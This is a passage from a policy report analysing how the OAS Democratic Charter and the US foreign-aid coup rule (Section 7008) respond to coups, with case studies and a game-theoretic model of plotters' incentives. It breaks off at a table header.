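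The Charter defines neither "interruption" nor "alteration". An interruption is usually a sudden break in constitutional rule, such as the arrest of a president. In an alteration, officeholders stay in place but change how the constitution works, for instance by packing a court or ignoring a legislature. Article 19 treats both as an "insurmountable obstacle" to a government's participation in the OAS, but Article 21 requires suspension only for an interruption. Under Article 20, the General Assembly can respond to an alteration with whatever decisions it considers appropriate.

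It is doubtful whether those decisions could include suspension. The Charter is a resolution of the General Assembly, so the treaty power to suspend still comes from the Washington Protocol, which applies only when a government has been overthrown by force. A president accused of dismantling democracy by decree could argue that the OAS has no legal power to suspend the country.

The condition for ending a suspension is just as open. Under Article 22, a suspension can be lifted once the situation that led to it "has been resolved", with no mention of an election, the ousted leader's return or a deadline. Unlike the African Union's rules, the Charter does not bar coup leaders from standing in the election that follows. But readmission, like suspension, needs the votes of two-thirds of the members, so just over a third can keep a country out even after it has held an election.

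### Peru: an election in place of a Congress

On 5 April 1992 Fujimori, with the army's support, closed Congress, suspended the constitution and began purging the courts. The OAS invoked Resolution 1080 the next day. Foreign ministers met on 13 April, deplored the takeover and sent a mission to Lima. The United States suspended all but humanitarian aid while Peru was trying to regain access to international credit.

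Fujimori first proposed a slow timetable that began with a plebiscite on his own actions. On 18 May he flew to the Bahamas, where the ministers were meeting again. He offered them elections within five months for a new congress that would also write a constitution. The ministers accepted his offer and did not insist that the old Congress return. Peru voted on 22 November, about a month late, with OAS observers present and two of the largest opposition parties boycotting. Fujimori's supporters won 44 of the 80 seats, and the OAS then closed the case.

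Outside pressure probably brought that election forward, and Fujimori kept the promise. But he ended up stronger than before. His party had held fewer than a fifth of the lower house seats in the old Congress. The new constitution allowed a president to serve two consecutive terms, and he won again in 1995. By accepting a new legislature instead of the one he had closed, the ministers let him keep most of what he had gained from the self-coup.

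### Venezuela: a promise that came too early

Pedro Carmona, the head of Venezuela's main business federation, took the presidency on 12 April 2002, after military commanders detained President Hugo Chávez and announced his resignation. Carmona's decree promised a presidential election within a year. It also dissolved the National Assembly, dismissed the Supreme Court and removed the elected state governors.

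Latin American presidents already meeting in Costa Rica condemned the takeover that day and asked for an OAS meeting. The US government initially blamed Chávez's side for the crisis. On 13 April the Permanent Council condemned the takeover and called a special General Assembly under Article 20, the first time members had used the Charter against a coup. Loyal soldiers brought Chávez back to the palace early the next morning, four days before the Assembly was due to meet.

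The OAS deserves little credit for Chávez's return to power. Crowds were demanding it, army units had refused to obey Carmona, and his decree had alarmed some of the officers who had initially supported him. On 13 April Carmona tried to win them back by reinstating the Assembly. An election timetable helps a leader only if he stays in power long enough to bargain over it, as Fujimori did with the army behind him. Carmona had also abolished almost every institution that could have made his promise of elections credible.

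### Honduras: an election that was not enough

On 26 June 2009, the Permanent Council agreed to send a commission to Honduras at the request of President Manuel Zelaya's government. Zelaya was planning a poll on rewriting the constitution, though the courts had declared the poll illegal. Two days later, before the commission could travel, soldiers seized him at home and flew him to Costa Rica. Congress installed its speaker, Roberto Micheletti, as president.

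The OAS demanded Zelaya's immediate and unconditional return. A special General Assembly gave the new government three days to comply, and on 4 July the members voted unanimously to suspend Honduras under Article 21.

Honduras already had a general election due on 29 November, and the main parties had chosen their candidates before the coup, so Micheletti did not need to invent a transition timetable. He promised to hold the vote on schedule and then leave office, and he did both. Porfirio Lobo, who had not led the coup, won. If an election had been the only condition for ending the suspension, Honduras would have regained its seat within weeks.

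Many members refused to accept the election result, because doing so would have meant that the coup leaders had only needed to wait five months. The Honduran Congress then voted against reinstating Zelaya for the last weeks of his term. The deadlock lasted until May 2011, when Colombia and Venezuela brokered an agreement between Lobo and Zelaya that let Zelaya return without facing prosecution. On 1 June the General Assembly readmitted Honduras by 32 votes to 1, with Ecuador opposed.

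Holding out won something that the election had not provided. But Zelaya's term had ended by then, so the original demand that he return to office could no longer be met. Lobo's government was also the one suspended for the extra eighteen months. The United States, which had never formally classed the events as a military coup, had recognised Lobo long before the suspension ended. A plotter looking at Honduras would have seen that an election might not end the diplomatic penalty, but that the coup had permanently removed the president.

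### Why incumbents rarely face the Charter

By Ratzlaff's count, only four leaders in Latin America and the Caribbean have been removed by their own armed forces since the Charter was adopted: in Venezuela in 2002, Haiti in 2004, Honduras in 2009 and Bolivia in 2019. The region now has no military governments. But half of the 34 countries that adopted the Charter were less free in 2025 than in 2002, according to scores Ratzlaff cites from Freedom House, a US group that rates political freedom. Ratzlaff argues that the main danger now comes from presidents who remove term limits, attack the press or govern through states of emergency, and that the OAS has often responded too late.

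Each such step may be lawful, or look lawful, and fall short of a complete breakdown, so other governments can always find a reason to wait. The Charter also favours the executive. Only a government can ask for help under Article 17, and a visit under Article 18 needs its consent. A legislature or court under attack from the president can invoke neither article, so it must persuade the Secretary General or a foreign government to use Article 20.

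The Secretary General tried this against Venezuela in May 2016, after President Nicolás Maduro's government had stripped the opposition-controlled legislature of much of its power. Members voted 20 to 12 merely to discuss his report. Two years later the General Assembly found an unconstitutional alteration in Venezuela, but only 19 members voted for the resolution, five fewer than a suspension required. Many Caribbean members had bought Venezuelan oil on easy credit, and several governments objected in principle to judging another country's institutions. Maduro had already given notice before that vote that Venezuela was leaving the OAS.

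A president can use the Charter for protection and then break its rules. In October 2022 President Pedro Castillo of Peru, who faced removal by Congress, invoked it, and the OAS sent a high-level delegation. On 7 December Castillo announced the dissolution of Congress and promised early elections for a new one that would write a constitution. Fujimori had made much the same offer thirty years earlier. The army would not support Castillo, and Congress removed him within hours.

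### Nicaragua and Bolivia in 2026

In July 2026 President Daniel Ortega of Nicaragua suggested that the country would hold no more elections in which opponents could try to take power. His government proposed constitutional changes that would ban "traitors to the homeland" from running for office and lengthen the presidential term from six years to seven. On 19 August the Permanent Council declared that representative democracy no longer existed in Nicaragua and voted 29 to 1 to call a meeting of foreign ministers, according to Dominican Republic Post's *International body votes to convene emergency meeting over Nicaragua* (2026).

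The Council relied on Articles 61 to 63 of the OAS's founding treaty, which deal with urgent common problems, rather than on the Democratic Charter. Nicaragua had left the OAS in 2023, so the OAS could not suspend it. CR Hoy's *OEA convoca reunión extraordinaria para analizar acciones contra Nicaragua* (2026) describes the resulting "meeting of consultation" as a rarely used instrument.

By the time the ministers met on 2 October, Nicaragua's legislature had excluded the opposition through an electoral reform. La Nación's *Países de la OEA acuerdan crear un grupo de negociación con Nicaragua* reports that the 32 active members agreed by consensus to seek direct talks through a negotiating group, which would report in sixty days. Ten countries had joined the group by early November. Estrategia & Negocios' *Diez países integran un grupo de la OEA para dar seguimiento* (2026) says they must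 draw up a plan for demanding elections and the unconditional release of political prisoners. El Financiero's *La OEA aprueba crear un grupo de trabajo para buscar un diálogo* notes that Nicaragua still has human rights obligations despite its departure. But the OAS has little left to withhold, so an incumbent who already controls the state and has left the organisation has no need to promise it an election.

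That year, governments cited the Charter's principles in support of Bolivia's incumbent president, Rodrigo Paz. At least twelve countries backed his government, and Jaime Aparicio, a former Bolivian ambassador to the OAS, argued in El Deber's *Exembajador de Bolivia ante la OEA* (2026) that the Charter covered the protection of democracy in Bolivia.

### Whether diplomacy is enough

Critics think the Charter is too weak because governments judge one another. A president deciding whether to condemn another for evading a term limit may want to evade one later, or may need the other's vote or oil. Levitt's finding that members defended democracy inconsistently in the 1990s and the votes on Venezuela both support this criticism. Ratzlaff adds that the OAS has sometimes given political cover to people who were undermining democracy.

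In AS/COA's *Why a Shield for Democracy in the Americas is Under Strain*, Thomas Legler accepts that the system is under strain but calls the Charter "a worthy bulwark." Its defenders can point to crises in which members used it without suspending anyone. In 2005 Nicaragua's legislature was trying to strip President Enrique Bolaños of much of his authority. Bolaños asked the OAS for help, and its envoys worked for an agreement that postponed the changes until after he left office. After the 2002 coup in Venezuela, the Secretary General led talks that produced a deal on a recall referendum, which Chávez won in 2004.

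In a more recent case, Guatemalan prosecutors tried to overturn Bernardo Arévalo's victory in the 2023 presidential election. The OAS sent observers, held repeated meetings and pressed for a transfer of power, and Arévalo took office in January 2024. Mass protests and US visa bans on Guatemalan politicians also put pressure on his opponents, so it is unclear how much the OAS contributed.

In Nicaragua in 2005 and Guatemala in 2023, the OAS helped an elected leader who wanted its support. Diplomacy has done much less against presidents such as Maduro and Ortega, who did not want help and could refuse it. In 2005 the former US president Jimmy Carter proposed that the OAS define "alteration" and "interruption" precisely and have certain events trigger a response automatically. Members would still have had to vote on a suspension, but they would also have had to discuss the case. They have not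 adopted the proposal.

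## How the United States cuts aid after a coup

Carter wanted certain events to trigger an OAS response automatically. On paper, the United States already has such a rule for its own aid, and it doesn't need other countries to agree. Section 7008 of the yearly act that funds foreign assistance stops aid to a government after the military has removed an elected leader, and lets aid resume once "a democratically elected government has taken office". But the State Department first has to conclude that the section applies, and in several well-known cases it avoided deciding.

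### What the section covers

Congress has to renew the rule every year because it is part of a spending act. The president signed the fiscal 2026 act on 3 February 2026 (Giamo and Harrington, 2026, *Fiscal Year 2026 Foreign Affairs Appropriations, Explained*). In the bill text, Section 7008 has the same wording as in fiscal 2024 (U.S. Congress, 2026, *Financial Services and General Government and National Security, Department of State*).

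The section applies to a country "whose duly elected head of government is deposed by military coup d'état or decree" or by a coup "in which the military plays a decisive role", so officers cannot avoid it just by naming a civilian leader. The act defines neither "duly elected" nor "decisive role". If a president won a fraudulent election or stayed on after a term expired, US officials can argue that the army removed nobody who was duly elected. The section does not cover a coup against a junta, whereas the African Union suspended Mali in 2021 over the arrest of two unelected leaders. It also does not cover a self-coup like Fujimori's, because the head of government stays in office.

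The ban covers bilateral economic aid, security aid, multilateral aid, and export and investment support, but only where the money goes directly to the government. Section 7027 of the same act generally lets nongovernmental organisations' programmes continue. Congress has also exempted many kinds of aid from such bans, including humanitarian relief, education, some health programmes, counternarcotics work and antiterrorism help for internal security forces. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Coup-Related Restrictions in U.S. Foreign Aid Appropriations* (2025), military aid that the State Department manages usually stops. The Defense Department's programmes for training and equipping foreign forces generally stop too, because the law behind them forbids assistance that other laws prohibit. The ban therefore mainly affects the army, while an ECOWAS border closure raises prices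 for everyone.

Aid for elections, democratic transitions and public participation in democratic processes can continue if officials consult the congressional committees that control spending. The United States can therefore help pay for the election that would end the aid cut.

Since fiscal 2023 the Secretary of State has also been able to waive the ban for an individual programme by certifying to those committees that the waiver is in the national security interest. The State Department first used this power in 2024 to give Gabon maritime security aid while its junta was still in office.

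### From El Salvador to a general rule

The present rule grew out of a worry about El Salvador, according to the 2023 edition of the Congressional Research Service's report. In the mid-1980s the United States was arming El Salvador's government against left-wing guerrillas, and members of Congress worried that Salvadoran officers might overthrow the elected president. They added a provision to the fiscal 1985 spending act to cut off aid to El Salvador after a coup. Congress extended the provision to all aid recipients the following year, and it has appeared in the annual acts since 1986, according to the report's 2021 edition. By the early 1990s the provision also allowed aid to resume once a democratically elected government took office.

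The 2009 coup in Honduras exposed a gap in the law, which at the time used the term "military coup". The State Department accepted that the army's arrest and expulsion of President Zelaya was a "coup d'état" but would not call it a "military coup". It cited "complex" factors, including that the legislature and judiciary had endorsed the soldiers' actions. Congress later changed the section's title from "military coups" to "coups d'état", and in the fiscal 2012 act it added the words about the military playing a decisive role.

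The waiver's origin is less certain. Brewer (2026), in *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes*, a Council on Foreign Relations playbook for US officials, attributes it to the Egyptian coup of 2013. But by fiscal 2023 Congress had been exempting aid to Egypt through separate language for nine years, so Egypt no longer needed a waiver. Lawmakers said the waiver would "improve consistency and transparency" in applying the section. That suggests they had a broader aim of giving officials a reason to admit that a coup had happened without losing every programme they wanted to keep.

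### Where Washington has applied the rule

The following table combines cases from the 2025 briefing with earlier ones that the Congressional Research Service (2022) listed.

| Country and year | US response | Basis or stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sudan, 1989 | Applied, still in force | Army overthrew an elected prime minister |
| Mali, 2020 | Applied, still in force | Army overthrew President Keïta |
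| Myanmar, 2021 | Applied, still in force | Army overthrew the elected civilian government |
| Guinea, 2021 | Applied, present status unclear | Army overthrew President Condé |
| Burkina Faso, 2022 | Applied, still in force | Army overthrew President Kaboré |
| Niger, 2023 | Applied, still in force | Army overthrew President Bazoum |
| Fiji, 2006 | Lifted | 2014 election |
| Madagascar, 2009 | Lifted | Elected government took office in 2014 |
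| Mali, 2012 | Lifted | 2013 election |
| Guinea-Bissau, 2012 | Lifted | 2014 election |
| Thailand, 2014 | Lifted | 2019 election |
| Gabon, 2023 | Lifted | 2025 election |
| Honduras, 2009 | Avoided, but aid suspended as policy | A coup but not a "military coup" |
| Niger, 2010 | Avoided, but aid suspended as policy | President had unlawfully extended his own rule |
| Egypt, 2013 | No finding | Officials said the law did not oblige them to make one |
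| Burkina Faso, 2014 | Avoided | Officials described a "popular uprising" |
| Zimbabwe, 2017 | Avoided | No reason given; officials had earlier rejected the president's 2013 re-election |
| Algeria, 2019 | No public position | No reason given |
| Chad, 2021 | Avoided | No reason given |

The United States had the most to lose from applying Section 7008 to Egypt. The Egyptian army removed an elected president, Mohamed Morsi, suspended the constitution and installed an interim president, which closely fits the law's trigger for cutting aid. But Egypt was receiving about 1.3 billion dollars a year in US military aid, and the Obama administration wanted to preserve the security relationship. Section 7008 sets no deadline or form for finding that a coup has occurred, so officials could decline to make that finding without openly breaking the law. They temporarily held back some military cooperation.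 Starting in fiscal 2014, Congress made funds available to Egypt, with conditions, despite any other legal restriction. An officer in another strategically important country could reasonably conclude that the ban was negotiable.

In Thailand, by contrast, the United States applied the section to a treaty ally, even though officials could have argued that the army had not deposed anyone who was duly elected. A court had removed the elected prime minister, Yingluck Shinawatra, two weeks before the army seized power from her caretaker successor. Only a few million dollars in aid was at stake, which probably made the finding easier.

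Officials have also been inconsistent when the ousted leader's election was disputed. The State Department had said that Robert Mugabe's 2013 re-election in Zimbabwe "did not represent the will of the Zimbabwean people", and officials did not apply the section after his removal. They applied it in Gabon, though Ali Bongo's August 2023 victory was also in dispute when soldiers removed him. The choice mattered less in Zimbabwe because other laws already barred the aid.

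Chad is a harder case than it looks because Idriss Déby died in battle rather than being deposed. His constitutional successor, the head of the National Assembly, had a weaker claim to a mandate because legislative elections were overdue. Brewer thinks Washington held back because Déby was not duly elected and because a contested succession might have destabilised the region. The text of the law supports the first reason but not the second.

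### An election, whoever wins it

To lift the ban, the Secretary of State must certify to Congress that a democratically elected government has taken office since aid ended. The ousted leader does not have to return. The section sets no minimum standard for the election and no deadline. Unlike the African Union's rules, it does not bar coup leaders from standing, so a general who seized power can satisfy the condition by winning the election.

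In three of the six cases in the table where the United States lifted the ban, the coup leader went on to head the government whose arrival ended the restriction: Frank Bainimarama in Fiji, Prayuth Chan-ocha in Thailand and Brice Oligui Nguema in Gabon. In the other three cases, Madagascar, Mali and Guinea-Bissau, someone else took office. African organisations, which had their own rules on who could stand, applied pressure in all three of those elections. Gabon was also subject to the African Union's bar on coup leaders standing, so African Union membership alone does not explain the difference.

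The State Department still has to judge whether a government is "democratically elected". Myanmar remained under restriction in July 2026 even though its military had staged an election the previous winter. But the law gives the department almost complete discretion in making that judgement.

Neither a promised election nor a civilian cabinet is enough to lift the ban. A power-sharing deal got Sudan readmitted to the African Union in 2019, but the United States still could not make the required certification because the new leaders were unelected. Congress instead passed a separate law allowing some kinds of aid. One question the Congressional Research Service raises for lawmakers is whether an unelected civilian government should be enough. Accepting one would reward compromise sooner, but would also let a junta recover its aid by appointing civilians it could later dismiss.

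### When to call it a coup

An election promise is more useful to a junta before the State Department finds that a coup took place. Until then, officials can pause aid as a matter of policy and restore it in return for whatever they consider adequate, including a transition timetable. They suspended aid to Honduras in 2009 and Niger in 2010 without a finding, which left them free to restart some programmes before an election. After a finding, the aid can resume only if an elected government takes office or an exemption or waiver applies.

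Brewer describes a dilemma over when to make the finding. If Washington declares a coup while the outcome is uncertain, it may help the attempt succeed. If it waits or makes no declaration, it may seem to accept the takeover and so weaken the norm against coups. The law's wording increases the first risk, because a finding means that the president has been "deposed", and a commander who is still deciding which side to support may take that as evidence that the coup has won.

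After the July 2023 coup in Niger, the United States paused some aid in August but delayed its formal finding that a coup had occurred. Meanwhile, it tried to negotiate a transition with the officers and kept cooperating with them. It also had about 1,000 troops in the country. Responsible Statecraft's *US finally recognizes coup in Niger. Now what?* dates the finding to 10 October, 76 days after the coup. Courthouse News reports that the finding formally suspended about $200 million in aid and that a separate US agency halted early work on a $302 million transport project. Food, health and humanitarian aid continued. The junta later forced the US troops out, strengthened its ties with Russia and repeatedly delayed elections.

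After Burkina Faso's coup in January 2022, U.S. officials waited twenty-five days before formally finding that a coup had taken place, hoping to secure a transition timetable and keep some security cooperation. Eight months after the coup, Captain Ibrahim Traoré overthrew the new ruler, and he too delayed elections. In Myanmar, the United States made its finding the day after the army took power in February 2021, but the generals did not change course. Neither approach produced the result the United States wanted, though nobody knows what the opposite timing would have done.

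Gabon is a more encouraging case. The United States announced a pause in some aid in late September, less than a month after the takeover, according to Reuters' *US pauses some foreign assistance programs for Gabon after coup* (2023). The Hill's *US suspends aid to Gabon after military takeover* describes the pause as an interim measure during a review. The coup finding followed in October. The waiver then allowed maritime cooperation to continue, and the junta held an election in April 2025. Brewer cites Gabon as an example of the "contain" strategy, in which officials accept that a coup has succeeded and bargain over what follows. They can seek terms such as a fixed timetable and a ban on coup leaders standing. Section 7008 lacks such a ban, so diplomats can use this bargaining to ask for one, but in Gabon the coup leader still stood.

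Brewer recommends that officials decide and announce whether the section applies within about thirty days. The law lets them wait indefinitely. A statutory deadline would make it harder for officials to stay silent, as they did over Egypt. It would also give a junta a date by which to offer an election timetable, and might force a finding while the ousted leader still had a chance of returning.

### Which countries are under restriction in late 2026

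Brewer's July 2026 list consists of Sudan, Mali, Myanmar, Burkina Faso and Niger. Guinea was on the Congressional Research Service's list in September 2025 but is not on Brewer's. Between the two lists, the United States publicly congratulated Mamady Doumbouya on his election. ECOWAS also lifted its last sanctions on Guinea, including those on individuals, in January 2026, as Africanews' *ECOWAS lifts all sanctions against Guinea* (2026) reports. These changes suggest that the US restriction has ended too. But only a certification to Congress can end it, and none has become public, so Guinea's legal status is uncertain.

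Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau, which had coups in late 2025, are not on the July list either, and no US finding on them is publicly known. After the takeover in Madagascar, a State Department spokesperson urged all sides to seek a peaceful solution in line with the constitutional order, according to News Central's *US Urges Madagascar to Uphold Constitutional Order*. Officials who wanted to avoid a finding could point out that, according to International IDEA's *Madagascar* (2025), parliament impeached President Rajoelina immediately before Colonel Randrianirina announced that the army had taken power. But the colonel's unit had joined the protests three days earlier, and the Thai case shows that a civilian institution's earlier decision need not rule out a finding.

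The wording about the military's "decisive role" covers only coups that happen after the act containing it becomes law. The coups in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau came before the fiscal 2026 act became law. Read literally, that act therefore bars aid to either country only if officials find a "military coup", the narrower category that they avoided in Honduras. Soldiers acted more openly in Guinea-Bissau, but officials could question whether President Embaló was still "duly elected", since his opponents argued that his term had ended in February 2025.

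Even a clear finding may not determine what happens to aid. In December 2026 the White House barred aid to Sudan's government for fiscal 2027, except humanitarian and trade-related assistance, because of the government's record on human trafficking, according to The Rio Times' *US Bars Non-Humanitarian Aid to Sudan* (2026). An election could satisfy Section 7008 but leave the trafficking ban in place, which makes the election worth less to Sudan's generals.

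### Less aid to take away

Section 7008 can hurt a junta only if the United States would otherwise have given it money. In 2025 the Trump administration froze foreign assistance, dismantled the US Agency for International Development, which had managed most civilian aid, and ended 80 per cent of global health awards, as the advocacy group Public Citizen recounts in *Trump's Bilateral Agreements Reshape Global Health Funding* (2026). The wording of the coup rule did not change, but it now applies to less money, and a government that has already lost its development programmes has less to fear from it.

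The United States had already cut aid to Madagascar before the coup there. Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; Madagascar 2025* lists reduced US aid among the causes of rising poverty that year, alongside severe drought and weak government spending on essential services. Because the cuts also affected countries with elected governments, keeping an elected government in office protected a country's aid less reliably than before.

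The effect on health aid is harder to predict. The United States used to send much of it through nongovernmental organisations, whose programmes could continue after a coup. Since late 2025 it has negotiated health agreements directly with governments, and a press release on allAfrica (2026) raises concerns that it is using them to obtain favourable terms on natural resources and access to health data. Money that goes to a health ministry is easier to classify as assistance "to the government", so the coup rule could cover more health aid. But Congress has exempted some health funds, and a US administration might not want to suspend an agreement that gives it access to minerals.

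The exemption for democracy aid also matters less if the United States funds fewer democracy programmes. The Congressional Research Service's *Democracy and Human Rights Promotion in the Trump Administration's Foreign Policy* finds that the 2025 national security strategy appears to be the first since the Cold War without goals for promoting democratic values worldwide. The Biden administration had largely kept to the coup rule in the Sahel, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Dubious Turn in the Sahel*. But by March 2026, Washington was trying to rebuild ties with military governments, including by lifting sanctions on Malian junta officials, according to Semafor's *Debatable*. Nick Checker, who heads the State Department's Africa bureau, defended the approach as pragmatic. Section 7008 still restricts aid to Mali, but it does not prevent the United States from normalising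 diplomatic relations, and doing so gives the junta some of what it wants without an election.

Military aid remains the most useful aid Washington can withhold, and Brewer calls security assistance a major attraction for partner governments. It is also the aid US officials are most reluctant to withhold, as the Gabon waiver showed, and Russia and China can offer substitutes. Recipients can now lose it for reasons unrelated to coups. *US strips millions in military aid from Europe and Mideast* (Lee, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the State Department moved 52 million dollars in military financing from Slovakia, North Macedonia, Tunisia and Iraq to Panama, Peru, Ecuador and Colombia. The purpose was to support conservative-leaning governments in Latin America.

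## How penalties and exit conditions change a plotter's choices

The African Union, ECOWAS, the OAS and the United States each withhold something from a government that comes to power by coup until it meets a condition. An officer who knows this must decide whether to attempt a coup and what to do with power if it succeeds. *Electoral Reversals* (Goemans and Marinov 2011), an earlier version of *Coups and Democracy* (Marinov and Goemans 2013), links the two decisions in a small model.

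### The model

A plotter starts with whatever the current government provides, in policy or money. Goemans and Marinov call the value of this status quo t_sq and measure it on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is the value of a failed coup and 1 is the value of holding on to power after a coup. A coup succeeds with probability α.

After a success, the plotter can call an election. This is worth t_m, which depends on how much the plotter likes the policies of the median voter, the person in the middle of the range of opinion. The alternative is to stay in power without a vote. That works with probability β, and is worth 1 if it works and 0 if it fails, so on average it is worth β. The plotter takes the better option, which makes the worth of winning, V, the larger of β and t_m. Looking ahead to this, the plotter attempts a coup if

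αV ≥ t_sq.

Plotters act if the status quo is worth no more to them than the threshold αV, which is the chance of winning (α) multiplied by the value of winning (V).

The same inequality separates different kinds of coup. If a fair election has just produced the government, t_sq equals t_m, and a coup followed by another election would risk failure just to restore the same policies. Only a plotter who means to keep power would attempt a coup then. Goemans and Marinov put Pinochet's coup in Chile and the Greek colonels' coup of 1967 in this group. But if corruption or repression has moved a government far from the median voter, a plotter may gain by removing it and letting people vote. Goemans and Marinov call this a "guardian coup" and give Turkey in 1960 and Portugal in 1974 as examples.

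*A coup for democracy?* (Goemans 2014) bases the plotter's choice on whether their views are closer to the median voter's or to the ruler's. The inequality is stricter because a coup can fail. A plotter who expects to hold an election needs α × t_m to be at least t_sq, where α is the probability that the coup succeeds, t_m is the value of the election to the plotter, and t_sq is the value of the status quo. If the coup has an even chance of success, the election must be worth at least twice as much as the status quo.

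### Why outsiders affect β more than α

Goemans and Marinov consider what might change the two probabilities. State weakness raises both because a weak state is easy to seize and hold, so coups are most common where elections are least likely to follow. Practice at staging coups raises only α. In Spain in 1981, the plotters forgot to cut the king's telephone line, and he used it to tell loyal officers to stay away from them. A more experienced army might have avoided that mistake but would not necessarily have found Spain easier to govern.

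Goemans and Marinov argue that Western pressure since the Cold War has mainly lowered β, because outsiders can rarely act before a coup is over but have plenty of time to set terms afterwards. Even governments with troops in the country are reluctant to join a fight for power. They cite a survey of French interventions in Africa that found only three attempts after 1990 to change the course of an unfolding coup. *Even Generals Need Friends* (Thyne, Powell and colleagues, 2018) gives some support to the claim about β. It finds that international reactions, especially those from powerful states, strongly influence how long coup leaders last.

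The claim about α is less secure. In their 2008 draft, Goemans and Marinov allowed that Western opposition might also make coups somewhat less likely to succeed. The December 2025 intervention in Benin clearly lowered α, but it depended on unusual circumstances, including French logistics and intelligence, according to Amani Africa's *Guinea-Bissau, not Benin, the real test of the efficacy of ECOWAS's response*. Still, plotters act on what they expect. Obasi, in *A Foiled Coup in Benin, and a Win for ECOWAS and Nigeria*, thinks the intervention warned others in the region, and plotters who heed the warning will assume a lower α.

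### A worked example

Let α be 0.5 and t_m be 0.4. These values are illustrative, but 0.5 is close to the historical record. In the 1950 to 2021 data used in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026), about 45 per cent of the country-years with a coup attempt had a successful one.

Suppose there are no penalties and β is 0.8. A winner prefers keeping power (0.8) to holding an election (0.4), so V is 0.8 and the threshold is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Plotters attempt a coup if t_sq is at most 0.4.

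If penalties cut β to 0.3, an election is the better option, V falls to 0.4 and the threshold falls to 0.2. The penalties deter plotters whose t_sq lies between 0.2 and 0.4. Plotters at 0.2 or below still attempt a coup, and they hold elections if they succeed.

These two effects begin at different penalty levels. As penalties push β down from 0.8 to 0.4, the threshold falls steadily, but winners still keep power. Once β drops below 0.4, winners hold elections and the threshold stops falling, because an election is always available to them. A moderate penalty can therefore deter some coups without producing any elections. Goemans and Marinov also argue that even a punishment too weak to force an election makes power worth less. If an election ends the penalty, a heavier penalty cannot push the threshold below α × t_m, which is 0.2 here.

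Outsiders can get below that floor by demanding more than an election. They might insist on prosecuting the coup leaders, as the African Charter does, or keep the penalty in place until the ousted president returns. If this reduced the value of holding an election to 0.2, V would be 0.3 and the threshold 0.15. Fewer plotters would attempt a coup, but those who succeeded would now stay in power, because staying would be worth 0.3 and an election only 0.2. ECOWAS had a similar problem in Niger in 2023, when it demanded that the officers reinstate President Bazoum. After Niger's 2010 coup, General Salou Djibo did hold elections, but Goemans notes that he first secured immunity for himself and his fellow plotters.

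Thyne and Hitch (2020) also think that harshness can backfire. In *Democratic versus Authoritarian Coups*, they argue that condemnation pushes coup leaders towards authoritarian rule because they fear for their survival, while support from democracies gives them a reason to hold elections. In the model, condemnation could backfire in this way if it made giving up power more dangerous, and so reduced t_m by more than it reduced β.

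### When a promise is enough

In Goemans and Marinov's model, coup leaders either hold elections or do not, and nobody makes promises. The following extension is original to this report, and its numbers are again only illustrative.

Suppose outsiders ease the penalties as soon as a junta announces an election date. The promise is easy to make and easy to break. Leaders can make it whether or not they intend to hold the vote, so outsiders learn almost nothing from it. But the aid or unfrozen money that follows helps the junta survive. If the promise raises β from 0.3 to 0.6, keeping power is again better than an election (0.6 against 0.4), and the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.3. Some plotters whom firm penalties would have deterred now attempt a coup, and all who succeed try to keep power, including those who would otherwise have held a vote.

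The extra attempts are an example of moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else will bear part of the loss. A plotter who expects forgiveness has a kind of insurance. Yet the threshold of 0.3 is still below 0.4, its level without penalties, so leniency encourages more coups than firm rules do but fewer than having no rules would. To encourage more coups than having no rules, a promise would have to bring the junta more than the penalty took away, perhaps through new aid for the transition, and so raise β above 0.8.

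Outsiders may accept a weak promise because their interests change once a coup has succeeded. They want the penalty to look certain beforehand, but afterwards, as the Council on Foreign Relations playbook for US officials explains, they have to choose between punishing the new rulers and staying on good terms with them. Thyne and Hitch recount that Eliot Engel, a senior member of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued against pulling away from Egypt after its 2013 coup because the generals would then have no reason to listen to Washington. That may have been sensible advice about Egypt, but a plotter elsewhere who expected the same reasoning to prevail would have less to fear from the US aid rule.

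Uneven enforcement can weaken deterrence as much as empty promises do. Thyne and Hitch point out that coup leaders have to guess how outsiders will apply their written policies. Suppose a plotter thinks full penalties and no penalties are equally likely, and will know which applies before deciding whether to hold an election. Winning is worth 0.4 with full penalties and 0.8 with none, or 0.6 on average, so the threshold is 0.3, the same as with empty promises. Counting elections would help show which problem had weakened the rules, though counting coups would not, since about half of successful plotters would hold an election under uneven enforcement and none would under empty promises.

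Incumbents can create moral hazard too. The model treats t_sq as fixed, but a president can change it, for example by paying officers less or by governing worse. Without penalties, a president in this example is safe only if the status quo is worth more than 0.4 to potential plotters. Firm penalties lower that threshold to 0.2. This result fits Odinkalu's complaint that the African rules shield incumbents, since the rules leave a president with less reason to satisfy potential plotters.

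### When the coup leader may stand

An election is less of a sacrifice if the coup leader can win it. The US aid rule and the Inter-American Democratic Charter do not forbid coup leaders from running, and the African Union has not always enforced its ban on their candidacy. Let p be the leader's chance of winning. Victory is worth 1, because the leader stays in office, and defeat is worth t_m. The election is then worth p + (1 − p) × t_m.

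Bermeo found that coup leaders or their favoured candidates won half of the elections that followed promissory coups and were judged acceptable by Western observers, so 0.5 is a reasonable value for p. The election is then worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. With firm penalties and β at 0.3, the threshold is 0.35. The penalties lower it by only 0.05, compared with 0.2 when the leader could not stand. Every winner holds an election, and half of them stay in office.

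If p is above two-thirds, an election is worth more than 0.8. Coup leaders would then call one even without penalties, so the penalties would deter nobody. A leader who appoints the judges and legislators before the vote may well have odds that good. Brice Oligui Nguema probably did in Gabon, where he installed the entire Constitutional Court, according to The Loop's *Guinea, Gabon, and the judicial certification of post-coup rule in Africa*. But arranging a victory costs money and can go wrong. *The Strategic Origins of Electoral Authoritarianism* (2017) describes autocrats as weighing the foreign rewards for holding elections against the costs and risks of controlling them. Those costs would bring an election's value below 0.7.

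If outsiders bar coup leaders from running for election, p falls to zero and the threshold returns to 0.2. But if the ban covers only the next election, the leader can wait. Andry Rajoelina, who took power in Madagascar in 2009, stayed out of the first presidential election after the coup and won the next one, in 2018. In *The International Community, Coups, and Electoral 'Attaboys*, Powell and Ben Hammou think coup leaders are learning to use elections to entrench themselves, and propose lifetime bans on holding power. A lifetime ban should deter more plotters, but it also gives a leader who has already taken power less reason to hold an election.

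### What each claim predicts

The table applies these thresholds to 200 potential plotters whose t_sq values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Half of all attempts succeed.

| Case | β | Worth of an election | Threshold | Attempts | Successful coups | Elections held by winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
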